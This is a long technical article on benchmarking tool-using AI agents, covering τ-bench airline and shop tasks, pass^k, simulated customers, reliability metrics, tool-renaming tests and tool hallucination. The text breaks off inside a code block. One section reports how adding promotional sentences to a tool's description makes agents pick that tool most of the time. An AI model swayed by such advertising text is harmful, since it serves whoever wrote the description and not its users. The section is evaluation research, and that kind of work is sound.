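The customer in the San Francisco task also has a basic economy ticket, which the policy doesn't allow agents to change. But that customer booked it 21 hours earlier, so the agent may cancel it. Both requests involve the same tool, and the agent can only tell which cancellation is allowed by checking the booking time in the database against the policy. A model that calls `cancel_reservation` whenever a customer asks to cancel would handle only one of the two requests correctly.

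Yao and colleagues tested how much models used the policy by removing it from the prompt. GPT-4o's success rate in the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, probably because common sense is enough to guess most of a shop's rules. In the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5's success rate in the airline tasks fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so it had apparently made little use of the policy.

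An unchanged database is weak evidence that an agent understood the rule. The EHGLP3 check would also pass an agent that transferred every customer to a human immediately. According to *Veritas* (2026), the reference solution changes nothing in 24 of the airline tasks, so even an agent that does nothing scores well above zero.

### pass^k and pass@k

GPT-4o mini's two attempts at the same cancellation show why a single run says little about reliability. Let $p_t$ be an agent's chance of success on task $t$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. If attempts are independent, then

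$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-p_t)^k.$$

`pass^k` is the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, and `pass@k` is the chance that at least one does. Both equal the ordinary pass rate when $k = 1$.

Testers don't know $p_t$, so they run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of these choices contain only successes. The estimates for one task are therefore

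$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts and $k = 4$. Then pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because only two attempts failed and any four must include a success. Raising the observed rate to the fourth power would give $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky count raises the fourth power more than an equally unlucky count lowers it.

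Agents with the same pass rate can differ greatly on both measures:

| Agent | Pass rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of success on every task | 0.75 | 0.996 | 0.32 |
| Always right on three quarters of tasks, always wrong on the rest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works would prefer the agent with a 75% chance of success on every task. In customer service, each customer gets one attempt, so pass^4 is the chance that four customers with the same request all get the right outcome.

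Both agents would fail a quarter of the airline's customers if every kind of request were equally common. With the consistent agent, though, the airline can find out which kinds of request fail and send those to its staff.

In 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, passed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Claude 3 Opus scored 44.2% and 34.7%. GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%. If its chance of passing had been 61.2% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have passed some tasks reliably and failed others often or always.

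The gap persists in newer models. On CAR-bench, a 2026 test of in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 had a pass rate of 68% and a pass^3 of 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower pass rate (67%) but a higher pass^3 (58%).

### When the customer also has to act

A phone company's agent has to ask the customer to switch off airplane mode on their phone, whereas an airline's agent can change a booking without the customer's help. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has 30 tools for checking and changing a simulated phone. The agent has 13 different tools, including one that enables roaming on the customer's account.

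A program builds the tasks by combining small problems, each with functions that cause it, fix it and check the fix. For example, one function turns on airplane mode, another toggles it, and a third checks whether the phone has service. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks this way and used 114 of them. The grader checks only whether everything works at the end.

GPT-4.1 passed 34% of these tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. To see how much of the difficulty came from guiding a customer, Barres and colleagues gave the agent a written description of the problem and let it use the phone's tools itself. GPT-4.1 gained 18 points and o4-mini 25. This change also removed the simulated customer's mistakes, but serious ones occurred in only 6% of sampled telecom conversations, so they can't explain most of the gain.

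Leading models have saturated the telecom tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a collection of published scores, lists 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 98.9% for GPT-5.4.

### Banking and voice

In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which fixes many of the old tasks and adds a banking domain and a voice version. The text version has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026).

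The airline's policy fits into the prompt, but in the banking tasks the agent has to search for the rules in 698 documents, and a task requires information from 18.6 of them on average. Some documents describe tools that the agent can use but that aren't in its list of tools. To handle a disputed payment, for instance, the agent might have to find the right procedure, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order.

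When Sierra's *τ³-Bench* launched, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of its banking tasks. The best score rose only to 40% when the testers gave models exactly the documents they needed, so the models failed mainly at applying the rules. Models did better when they could explore the documents with shell commands than when they used a conventional search tool, but they took longer.

The best score rose to 37.4% by May, according to Barres' *news*, a page on the website of one of the benchmark's creators. By December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, so the increase since May may not come entirely from better models.

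In the voice version, the simulated caller may have an accent, a bad connection and café noise in the background. At launch, text models with reasoning passed about 85% of the tasks and text models without it about 54%. Voice agents passed between 31% and 51% with clean audio, but 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. The most common problem was confirming the caller's identity. If an agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it can't find the account, and the rest of the task fails.

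### Faulty tasks and a crowded leaderboard

Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 have wrong reference answers, ambiguous descriptions, instructions that contradict the policy or similar faults, according to the *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a group that tests agents. (These aren't the same 24 tasks whose reference solution changes nothing.) The highest score was 58.8% on the full set and, according to Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, 83.1% on the 26 sound tasks.

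One of the group's own harnesses was also faulty. It showed worked examples to the model before each task, and these turned out to include tasks from the test. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* records that the group removed all of that harness's results in December 2025.

*MAD-OPD* (2026) counts more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks in the current release. Scores from before and after the fixes aren't comparable, though both often appear under the name τ²-bench.

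GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's airline leaderboard in November 2026 with 80.0%, and another 38 entries scored at least 75%. Shopot's *tau2 bench airline*, another copy of the leaderboard, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.2% and Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7%. GPT-5.1 is about a year old and far behind Fable 5.1 on most other tests. The test is probably at least part of the reason such different models all stop at around 80%. OpenRouter uses these tasks mainly to compare companies that run the same model.

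### Is a simulated customer a fair stand-in?

One possible source of that limit is the simulated customer. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent:

| Domain | Conversations with a simulator error (%) | With an error that made success impossible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47 | 13 |
| Shop | 40 | 12 |
| Telecom | 16 | 6 |

At the airline rate, even a perfect agent would score only 87%. The telecom customer made fewer mistakes because it could answer many questions by checking the simulated phone, whereas the airline customer had to work from a written instruction. (OpenRouter uses a different simulator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its error rate may differ. It sometimes ends the conversation before the agent has finished.)

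Simulator errors can also help the agent, such as when a simulator reveals its hidden instruction or gives information before the agent asks for it. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated telecom customer who volunteers the name John Smith in the opening message. The agent then gets credit for the conversation without having to find out who the customer is.

A simulator that follows its instructions perfectly may still behave differently from a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 original τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulators were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, objected less often when something went wrong, and tended to rate the agent's service more favorably.

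Such polite simulated customers can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the shop tasks. The simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model that played the customer shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

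A simulated customer is good enough for comparing agents if they all face the same simulator and the gaps between their scores are large, but not for predicting how many real customers an agent would serve correctly. Nine points is also more than the gap between first and 39th place on OpenRouter's leaderboard, so scores from tests with different simulators can't establish which of two leading agents is better.

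### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

pass^k mixes accuracy with consistency, since an agent can raise it just by succeeding more often. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant. They ran each task five times and used twelve measures in four groups:

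- **Consistency:** whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Robustness:** how much of its accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or the request has different wording.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, such as charging the wrong amount, and how serious the violation is.

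For the outcomes, the consistency of one task is

$$C = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2,$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful attempts. Five successes in five attempts give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

An error in the first version of this formula gave every task with mixed outcomes a score of zero, so the average was the share of tasks on which all five attempts had the same outcome. The older scores for the airline tasks still appear to be calculated this way. For example, one agent succeeded in 78.5% of its attempts but had the same outcome every time on only half of the tasks, so its pass^5 can't have been higher than 50%.

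Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the corrected scores for both benchmarks together. These are the figures for the least and most accurate of the 15 agents:

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
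| Consistency of outcomes | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Safety (not part of overall reliability) | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The small rise in overall reliability partly reflects how the researchers built the index. Robustness makes up a third of the index, and the weakest agent already scored 0.92 on it. That agent also scored high for consistent outcomes because it failed most tasks every time. An agent that improves from nearly always failing to succeeding half the time scores lower for consistency. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents are almost as unreliable in practice as they were in 2024.

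The scores for telling successes from failures are stronger evidence of a problem. Each score is the probability that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent scored 0.54. Its confidence matched its average accuracy fairly well but barely indicated which attempts had failed, so an airline couldn't use it to decide which conversations its staff should check. The best agent on this measure scored only 0.75.

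Consistency is also still low in absolute terms, even though the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some lost accuracy when the same request was worded differently. Violations became rarer in newer models, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund, like the $208 promised for EHGLP3.

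These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and a language model judged the violations. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* also points out that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years, though the researchers don't expect it to.

They argue that an agent working alone where mistakes are costly needs to succeed in 99.9% to 99.999% of cases before the pattern of its failures stops mattering. Current benchmarks are far too small to show that an agent is this reliable. A tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, and the airline results come from about 130 attempts per agent. The tasks and the simulated customer would also have to be almost free of errors, since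 one faulty task in 26 would limit a perfect agent to a 96% success rate.

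## Whether models read a tool's description or go by its name

In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, some agents became less accurate when the same request was worded differently. A controlled change like this is called a *perturbation*. Changing the tool instead of the request can help show whether a model reads the tool's description or completes a familiar pattern.

### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

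A model that reads a tool's description should still be able to use the tool under a new name, as in the earlier example of `fn_17`. But if the developer changes what the tool does or how it takes its arguments, the model's calls should change too. The table shows this for the booking tool from the first section, supposing the airline also has a tool called `cancel_booking`.

| Change | A model that reads the descriptions | A model that goes by familiar names and formats |
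|---|---|---|
| Rename `change_booking` to `fn_17` | Calls `fn_17` | Writes `change_booking` anyway, or picks another tool |
| Reword the description, keeping its meaning | Makes the same call | Makes the same call |
| Swap the two tools' names, leaving the descriptions in place | Calls the tool now named `cancel_booking` | Calls `change_booking`, which now cancels the flight |
| Change the date format in the description to DD/MM/YYYY | Writes 18/12/2026 | Writes 2026-12-18 |

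The second row is easy to misjudge. A model that never looks at the description will also be unaffected when someone rewords it, so stability under rewording isn't evidence of understanding. The other three rows separate the two models. Carrying on as before after a change that matters is probably the clearest sign of pattern completion, but most published tests only rename, reword or add tools. (Gorilla's edited documentation pages are an exception.)

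A good test also changes one thing at a time. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that changes tool names, description wording and argument names separately, while keeping the descriptions accurate. Every list has at most ten tools, so a longer prompt can't explain a lower score.

### Misspelt, meaningless and shuffled names

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RoTBench*, took 105 requests and 568 tools and changed the names but not the descriptions. In one set they misspelt names by adding, dropping or replacing up to a third of the characters. In another they reversed the names or replaced them with random strings. In a third they shuffled the names among the tools, so that almost every tool had another tool's name. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, later ran the same sets on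 small open models. These are the percentages of cases in which the model picked the right tool, with each model's release year:

| | Original names | Misspelt | Meaningless | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 56.2 | 34.8 | 31.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 49.5 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 58.1 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 75.2 | 59.0 | 69.5 | 56.2 |
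| GPT-4 (2023) | 80.0 | 77.1 | 84.3 | 60.0 |
| Three students | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 85.7 |

(The numbers before "B" are billions of parameters. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its models. Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 3B, but it picked the right tool only 12.4% of the time even with the original names.)

The students had the same documentation as the models and hardly noticed the changes. The descriptions therefore contained enough information to choose the correct tool, which is the standard set by OpenAI's "intern test".

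The percentages understate the effect of tool names, because only half of the 210 cases in each altered set change them. The other half change parameters. Ye and colleagues found that parameter changes had little effect on which tool their models picked. If they had none, the accuracy on the cases with changed tool names is

$$s_{\text{names}} = 2\,s_{\text{set}} - s_{\text{original}}.$$

With shuffled names, accuracy is 39% for Llama 3.1 8B and 40% for GPT-4. A model that went only by names would almost never be right, since nearly every name points to the wrong tool, so both models must have used the descriptions fairly often. But GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, so it often followed the name when the name and description disagreed.

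GPT-4 did well with meaningless names, which fits this account. It used the description when the name gave no information, but often went by a misleading name.

The small models show the opposite pattern. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.6% with shuffled names and only 31.9% with meaningless ones. This is harder to explain, because a model that relies on names should do worse when they are misleading than when they carry no information. Lee and colleagues conclude that plausible names help a model even when they belong to other tools.

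A more mundane explanation is that small models have trouble writing strange names. Ye and colleagues saw a similar problem in the GPT models. Given a tool named `predOict_aTge`, a model would choose it correctly and then write `predict_age`, which doesn't exist. Such corrections caused 34% of GPT-3.5's selection errors in the misspelt set and 29% of GPT-4's. In these cases the model had understood which tool it needed and fell back on pattern completion only when writing the name.

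Other things probably also went wrong besides the choice of tool. In the misspelt and meaningless sets, Ye and colleagues renamed a random half of the tools, so the correct tool had a new name in only about a quarter of all cases. If Llama 3.1 8B had failed all of those cases and done as well as before on the rest, it would have scored about 44%. It scored 37.1% and 31.9% on the two sets, so strange names on other tools or on parameters must have caused failures too.

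Constrained decoding, which lets the model write only names on the list, could show how much of the loss comes from writing names incorrectly. Lee and colleagues tried it with the original names, and Qwen2.5 7B rose from 49.5% to 78.1%. Many of its apparent selection errors were therefore formatting errors. Llama 3.1 8B gained less than 7 points. The same experiment with the altered names would be more informative.

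Ye and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on trajectories with altered names. It scored 76.2% with the original names and 65.2% in the shuffled set, more than GPT-4. Training therefore seems able to weaken reliance on names. But GPT-4 had written the training requests using the test's 105 requests as examples, so some of the improvement may come from the similarity between the training and test requests.

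### Good names are evidence too

Someone might object that this is an odd standard for models. Developers name tools to show what they do, and programmers often choose functions by name. A name is part of the documentation, so using it isn't a failure to understand the tool.

Lee and colleagues' main experiment supports this objection in part. They looked for the names that a model itself finds most natural. Given only a tool's description, the model suggests 32 names, and the method keeps the one with the most near-duplicates among the others. The score of a suggestion $s_i$ is

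$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}\big[d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\big],$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one name into another, $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest suggestion, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A tool called Figlet, which turns text into ASCII lettering, became `ascii_converter`.

Llama 3.1 8B picked the right tool in 68.6% of cases with its own names for tools and parameters, compared with 58.1% with the old names. People also tended to prefer the new names. Three annotators with software experience compared the old and new names of 199 tools from another benchmark. They preferred the new name in about half of their judgments and the old one in only a tenth.

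But the same result also shows that the model had been making poor use of the descriptions. It had written the new names from the descriptions alone, so they contained no new information about the tools. A model that already used the descriptions fully would have had little to gain. (Some of the gain probably comes from names that are easier to write. On the other benchmark, the new names cut the number of calls to nonexistent tools by 80%.)

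Larger models gained less. GPT-4.1 mini (2025) rose from 79.1% to 82.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B (2024) fell from 75.2% to 74.3%.

The objection is right that a drop after renaming doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding. A fair comparison is with people who have the same documentation, and the students switched to the descriptions when the names stopped helping. Shuffled names are the least fair change, though, because in practice a description can be out of date just as a name can be wrong. A cautious person who found a tool named `cancel_booking` described as changing dates might refuse to use it until someone explained the mismatch.

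### Rephrased requests and longer lists

In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) rephrased the requests in 200 single-turn BFCL tasks without changing the tools. They tested nine models from 2024. The open models were Granite 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V2.5 (236 billion parameters). The others, whose sizes aren't public, were GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

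Accuracy fell by between 7 and 17.5 points when the requests were rephrased, but most of the loss came from the grader, BFCL's syntax-tree check, so the drop is weak evidence that the models depended on the exact wording. One request asked about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the reference accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL". The rephrased request used "Miami,FL", the models wrote "Miami, FL", and the grader failed them, although it would have accepted "FL" alone.

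Mismatched values like this accounted for 70% to 90% of the errors. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, failed 7 of the 200 tasks before the change and 35 after it. If 70% to 90% of those 35 failures were mismatched values, only about 4 to 10 had another cause, which is close to the 7 before the change. Not every mismatch was the grader's fault, but these results are only weak evidence that rephrasing confuses the models.

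In a second experiment, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor kept the original requests and added about three related functions to each list, raising the average from 2.7 to 5.6. Accuracy fell by 1 point for Qwen2.5 72B and by 7.5 for Granite 3.1 8B, with the other models in between, and this time the errors were real. One agent, when asked for Manchester United's Premier League ranking, called a new function that returns the whole league table instead of the function that looks up one team.

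That mistake is hard to classify. The agent may have matched the words "league" and "ranking", or it may have read both descriptions and judged the table good enough because it contains the answer. A grader that checked the final answer might have let the mistake pass.

### Descriptions that advertise

Editing a tool's description can change which tool a model picks, so models do not go by name alone. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that did the same thing and edited the description of one. Adding a single sentence made GPT-4.1 (2025, size undisclosed) and Qwen2.5 7B use the edited tool more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several edits raised this to more than eleven times as often, giving the edited tool over 90% of the calls. The published version, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*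 (2025), extends the comparison to 17 models.

Models do read descriptions, at least in the sense that the text affects which tool they choose. But the edits to the description did not change what the tool did, and a model that understood this would have had no reason for such a strong preference. The order in which the tools were listed also affected the choice.

Most benchmarks would miss a model's preference for the more confidently described of two identical tools, because either tool completes the task. The preference matters more where companies write their own descriptions and compete to have agents use their services. A person choosing between two identical services might also pick the one with the more confident description, but could look for reviews first.

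### Interfaces that change after deployment

Tools also change for ordinary reasons, and the agents that use them may not be updated to match. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) simulated such changes in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*. To check whether the changes were realistic, they compared them with 11 changelog entries from Notion and the payment company Stripe. Six entries directly matched their edits to documentation or parameters, and three more resembled their addition of a similar tool.

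Their main model was Qwen3.5 9B, from 2026. On 300 tasks based on group conversations, they measured these drops in accuracy:

| Change | Drop (points) |
|---|---|
| Edited descriptions, for example with outdated examples that use old parameter names | 1.3 |
| Renamed or reordered parameters | 0.7 |
| One added tool with an overlapping description | 4.7 |
| All of these together | 5.0 |

The first two drops were about four and two tasks out of 300, so they could be noise. The renamed parameters are better evidence that the model read the descriptions, because it had to write the new names and nearly always did.

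These tasks originally offered only one tool each, so the model had no choice of tool until Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a second. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the model would choose a tool by its name.

In a test on 200 BFCL tasks with more changes and three similar tools added, Qwen3.5 9B failed 45 tasks that it had passed before. In all 45, the call was invalid or incomplete, for example because it had no tool name. When a program listed the errors and the model tried again, it passed 33 of the 45 tasks. Trying again without that list helped very little.

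Briefly restating each tool's name, description and required fields in the first prompt also prevented most of the damage, even though this added no new facts about the tool. In a separate comparison, accuracy on the changed interfaces was 81.0% with the restatement and 64.0% without it. Like GPT-4o after a network error in WAREX, the model could act correctly when something in the prompt directed it to, but often didn't by default.

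GPT-4o mini (2024) lost only 2.5 points on the same kind of BFCL test, from 86.5% to 84.0%. The researchers also tried three other open models: Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (2026), which activates 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, Llama 4 Scout (2025, 109 billion parameters) and Mistral Small 3.2 24B (2025). They inspected 13 of these models' failures that remained on the conversation tasks after a repair attempt. Eleven were differences such as "the office" instead of "Office", so strict matching can exaggerate a model's sensitivity to changes here too.

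### When there is nothing to read

OpaqueToolsBench disguises tools' names and leaves their documentation missing or incomplete. A model can't rely on a description in its prompt, as it can in the renaming tests, so it has to work out an equivalent one by trying the tools. The benchmark measures how much the model improves as it does this.

Hallinan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, both from August 2025 and of undisclosed size. In their method, the model attempts a task, GPT-5 reads the record of the attempt and rewrites the tools' documentation, and the model tries again with the new documentation.

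With simple functions from BFCL this works well. When the models had a function's description but no information about its parameters, they scored zero at first because they kept calling the functions with no arguments. After a few rounds they reached 86%, compared with 95% with the original documentation. With neither descriptions nor parameter names, GPT-5 reached 80%. But these functions do familiar things, such as fetching the weather or computing an area, so pattern completion can still help. One informative error message may be enough for the model to recognize the function and fill in the rest from memory.

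The other two environments are harder to solve that way. In one, the agent answers BrowseComp-Plus questions with unlabelled search tools that each cover a different subject. In the other, it plays chess by choosing which of several unlabelled chess programs should make the next move. These are GPT-5's results:

| Environment and measure | No documentation (%) | After learning (%) | Accurate documentation (%) |
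|---|---|---|---|
| Search, correct answers | 18.1 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| Chess programs for different phases of the game, best one chosen | 23.5 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Chess programs of different strength, best one chosen | 24.9 | 29.1 | 100 |

In the search environment, what GPT-5 learned was worth almost as much as accurate documentation. (When the agent also had a tool that searched everything, learning added only 0.3 points.)

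The last row has three programs, and the strongest is always the best choice. An agent choosing at random would pick it a third of the time, so GPT-5 did no better than chance even after learning. Its playing strength rose from 1572 to 1756 Elo, the standard chess rating, but with accurate documentation it reached 2341.

Hallinan and colleagues publish the descriptions that GPT-5 wrote, and these help explain the result. GPT-5 described the weakest program as "best when you want a decisive, forcing solution" and the strongest as suited to stabilizing a position. It didn't say in any of the three descriptions that one program is stronger than another. For the set in which each program is meant for a different phase of the game, GPT-5 described the middlegame and endgame programs more or less correctly, but it recommended the opening program for endgames, where that program plays random moves.

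The wrong descriptions read like ordinary chess commentary. I think this is pattern completion in the documentation itself, because GPT-5 explained differences in the results with familiar playing styles that the programs don't have. But its evidence was poor. It saw only ten-move excerpts with an engine's evaluation of the final position, and a person might also struggle to rank the programs from that.

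### What is missing for current models

There is little published evidence on whether recent models read a tool's description or go by its name. In the closest broad test, *ToolRobustBench* (2026), the average success rate of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell from 97.9% to 91.8% after changes to the tools' interfaces.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) finds, for each of 15 tools, a direction in the model's internal activity that makes the model call that tool when strengthened. When the tools' names were shuffled, the direction for a tool produced the name given in the list, rather than the name a reader would expect, in five of seven models. This suggests that those models connect a tool with its label in the prompt, but it doesn't show that they use the description to decide which tool a request needs.

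No one appears to have published a test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 with tool names replaced or shuffled, or one that checks whether they follow a description after it changes in a way that matters. Such a test would take little work, since RoTBench has only 105 requests and the students' results already provide a standard for comparison. Based on the older results, I expect these models to handle meaningless names easily, as GPT-4 did in 2023. I'm less sure about shuffled names, because GPT-4 did much worse with those, and its successors may still go by a familiar name when the description contradicts it.

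## Deciding when to call a tool and what to make of its output

A model can read every tool description correctly and still use tools badly. It may guess when a tool would have given the right answer, or call a tool when none fits the request. After the call, it may trust a wrong result or give up because of a momentary error.

### How the prompt changes the decision to call

In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave open models multiple-choice questions about molecules, along with tools that compute the answers. They worded the instruction in five ways, none of which mentioned the tools. On a question about how many heavy atoms a molecule has, Qwen3-8B called the tool under four of the wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and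 got the answer wrong.

If a model calls a tool on a share $c$ of the questions, its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = a_0 + c\,(a_1 - a_0),$$

where $a_1$ is its accuracy on the questions where it calls a tool and $a_0$ its accuracy on the rest. On the molecule questions, $a_1$ was at least 97%. If $a_0$ is 50%, the model scores about 92% when it calls on nine questions in ten and 74% when it calls on half of them, though it knows just as much chemistry in both cases.

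Qwen2.5-72B's call rate varied the most with wording. It called a tool on at most 3% of the questions when the wording asked for the answer alone, and on at least 61% under each of the other wordings. This is defensible, because a model told to give only the answer might interpret that as forbidding tool calls. When the researchers removed that instruction, the model called tools under every wording, but the removal had little effect on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. For some models, moving the tool description into the system prompt changed the call rate under a given wording by up to a half.

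Three of the models called a tool on every molecule question once they could use their built-in call format instead of a plain-text one. Most applications use the built-in format, so the plain-text results probably exaggerate the problem. Even with the built-in format, Mistral Small's call rate on questions about financial tables ranged from 28% to 90%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

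The wording can also change which model scores higher. On the molecule questions, each model in 4 of 15 pairs led the other by more than 5 points under some wording when they used plain-text tools, but this happened in no pair without tools.

### Calling a tool that isn't there

*Tool hallucination* means inventing a tool or using one that can't do the job. BFCL's irrelevance category checks only that a model makes no call when no function fits. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) also tests what the model does instead. Its questions all need a tool, so the model should call one, ask for a missing detail or state that the available tools can't help, and answering directly is always wrong. The mismatches between question and tool are subtle, as when a user asks for students' grades and the model can search only a database of student records.

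GPT-4o, from 2024, chose the right kind of response 61% of the time. When the prompt contained no tools at all, it still called one in 26% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 41%. (Both rates are rough, because only 18 of the questions in that test came without tools.)

Ross and colleagues also showed that training can reduce calls to nonexistent tools. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of good and bad responses to similar questions, its rate of such calls fell from 19% to 1.2%, while its accuracy on BFCL's live calls stayed at about 62%. Adding the questions to ordinary imitation training instead made the model too cautious, and its accuracy on the live calls fell to 57.5%.

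Training a model to reason can have the opposite effect. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, such as a question about the current time in a certain village, and then withheld that tool. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on tool tasks, both with and without a written reasoning step before each call. They also tested Qwen3-32B, which has a thinking mode that users can switch off.

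| Model | Tool hallucination with no tools (%) | With one irrelevant tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| Trained to call directly | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 8.8 | 50.7 |

A developer who looked only at BFCL would have seen the model trained to reason improve, with its score on the conversations rising from 13.6% to 23.5%. Practice with tools can't be the whole cause of the hallucinations, since training on math problems without any tools also made them more frequent. Some of the difference between the two training methods may come from how much each model learned, because the model that reasoned learned its training task much better, with an average reward of 0.45 against 0.28. In Qwen3-32B, thinking had only a small effect, far smaller than that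 of offering the model an irrelevant tool.

Yin and colleagues found that a form of preference training reduced hallucination but made the model less useful, and they conclude that this trade-off is unavoidable. The result from Ross and colleagues is evidence against that conclusion, at least for single calls.

### Tracing a failure to the step where it began

After calling a tool, a model has to interpret the output. *ToolRobustBench* compares this step with the earlier ones by altering one part of the process at a time. Its 48 basic tasks use 16 simulated tools that always return the same result for the same arguments. Each of seven models attempted every task in 42 altered versions and four unaltered runs, for a total of 15,456 attempts.

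| What changed | Example | Average success (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 97.9 | 100 |
| Tool interface | An internal code replaces the tool's name | 91.8 | 96.8 |
| User's request | The user adds a conflicting condition | 77.3 | 78.5 |
| Running of the tool | The tool times out after returning part of the result | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| Tool's output | A field is missing or a value is out of date | 45.5 | 56.8 |

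For each failed attempt, a program looks for the first of five stages that went wrong: choosing the tool, understanding its schema, filling in the arguments, handling the result, or completing the task. The visible error can appear at a later stage than its cause.

One task asks for the way from a hotel to an expo by metro, "not just the time." The right tool is `calculate_route`, but the list also contains `estimate_travel_time`. Suppose that the benchmark disguises the names and the model picks the wrong tool. Suppose also that the travel-time tool needs a departure time instead of a means of transport (in the benchmark, both tools take the same arguments). The model then writes:

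```json
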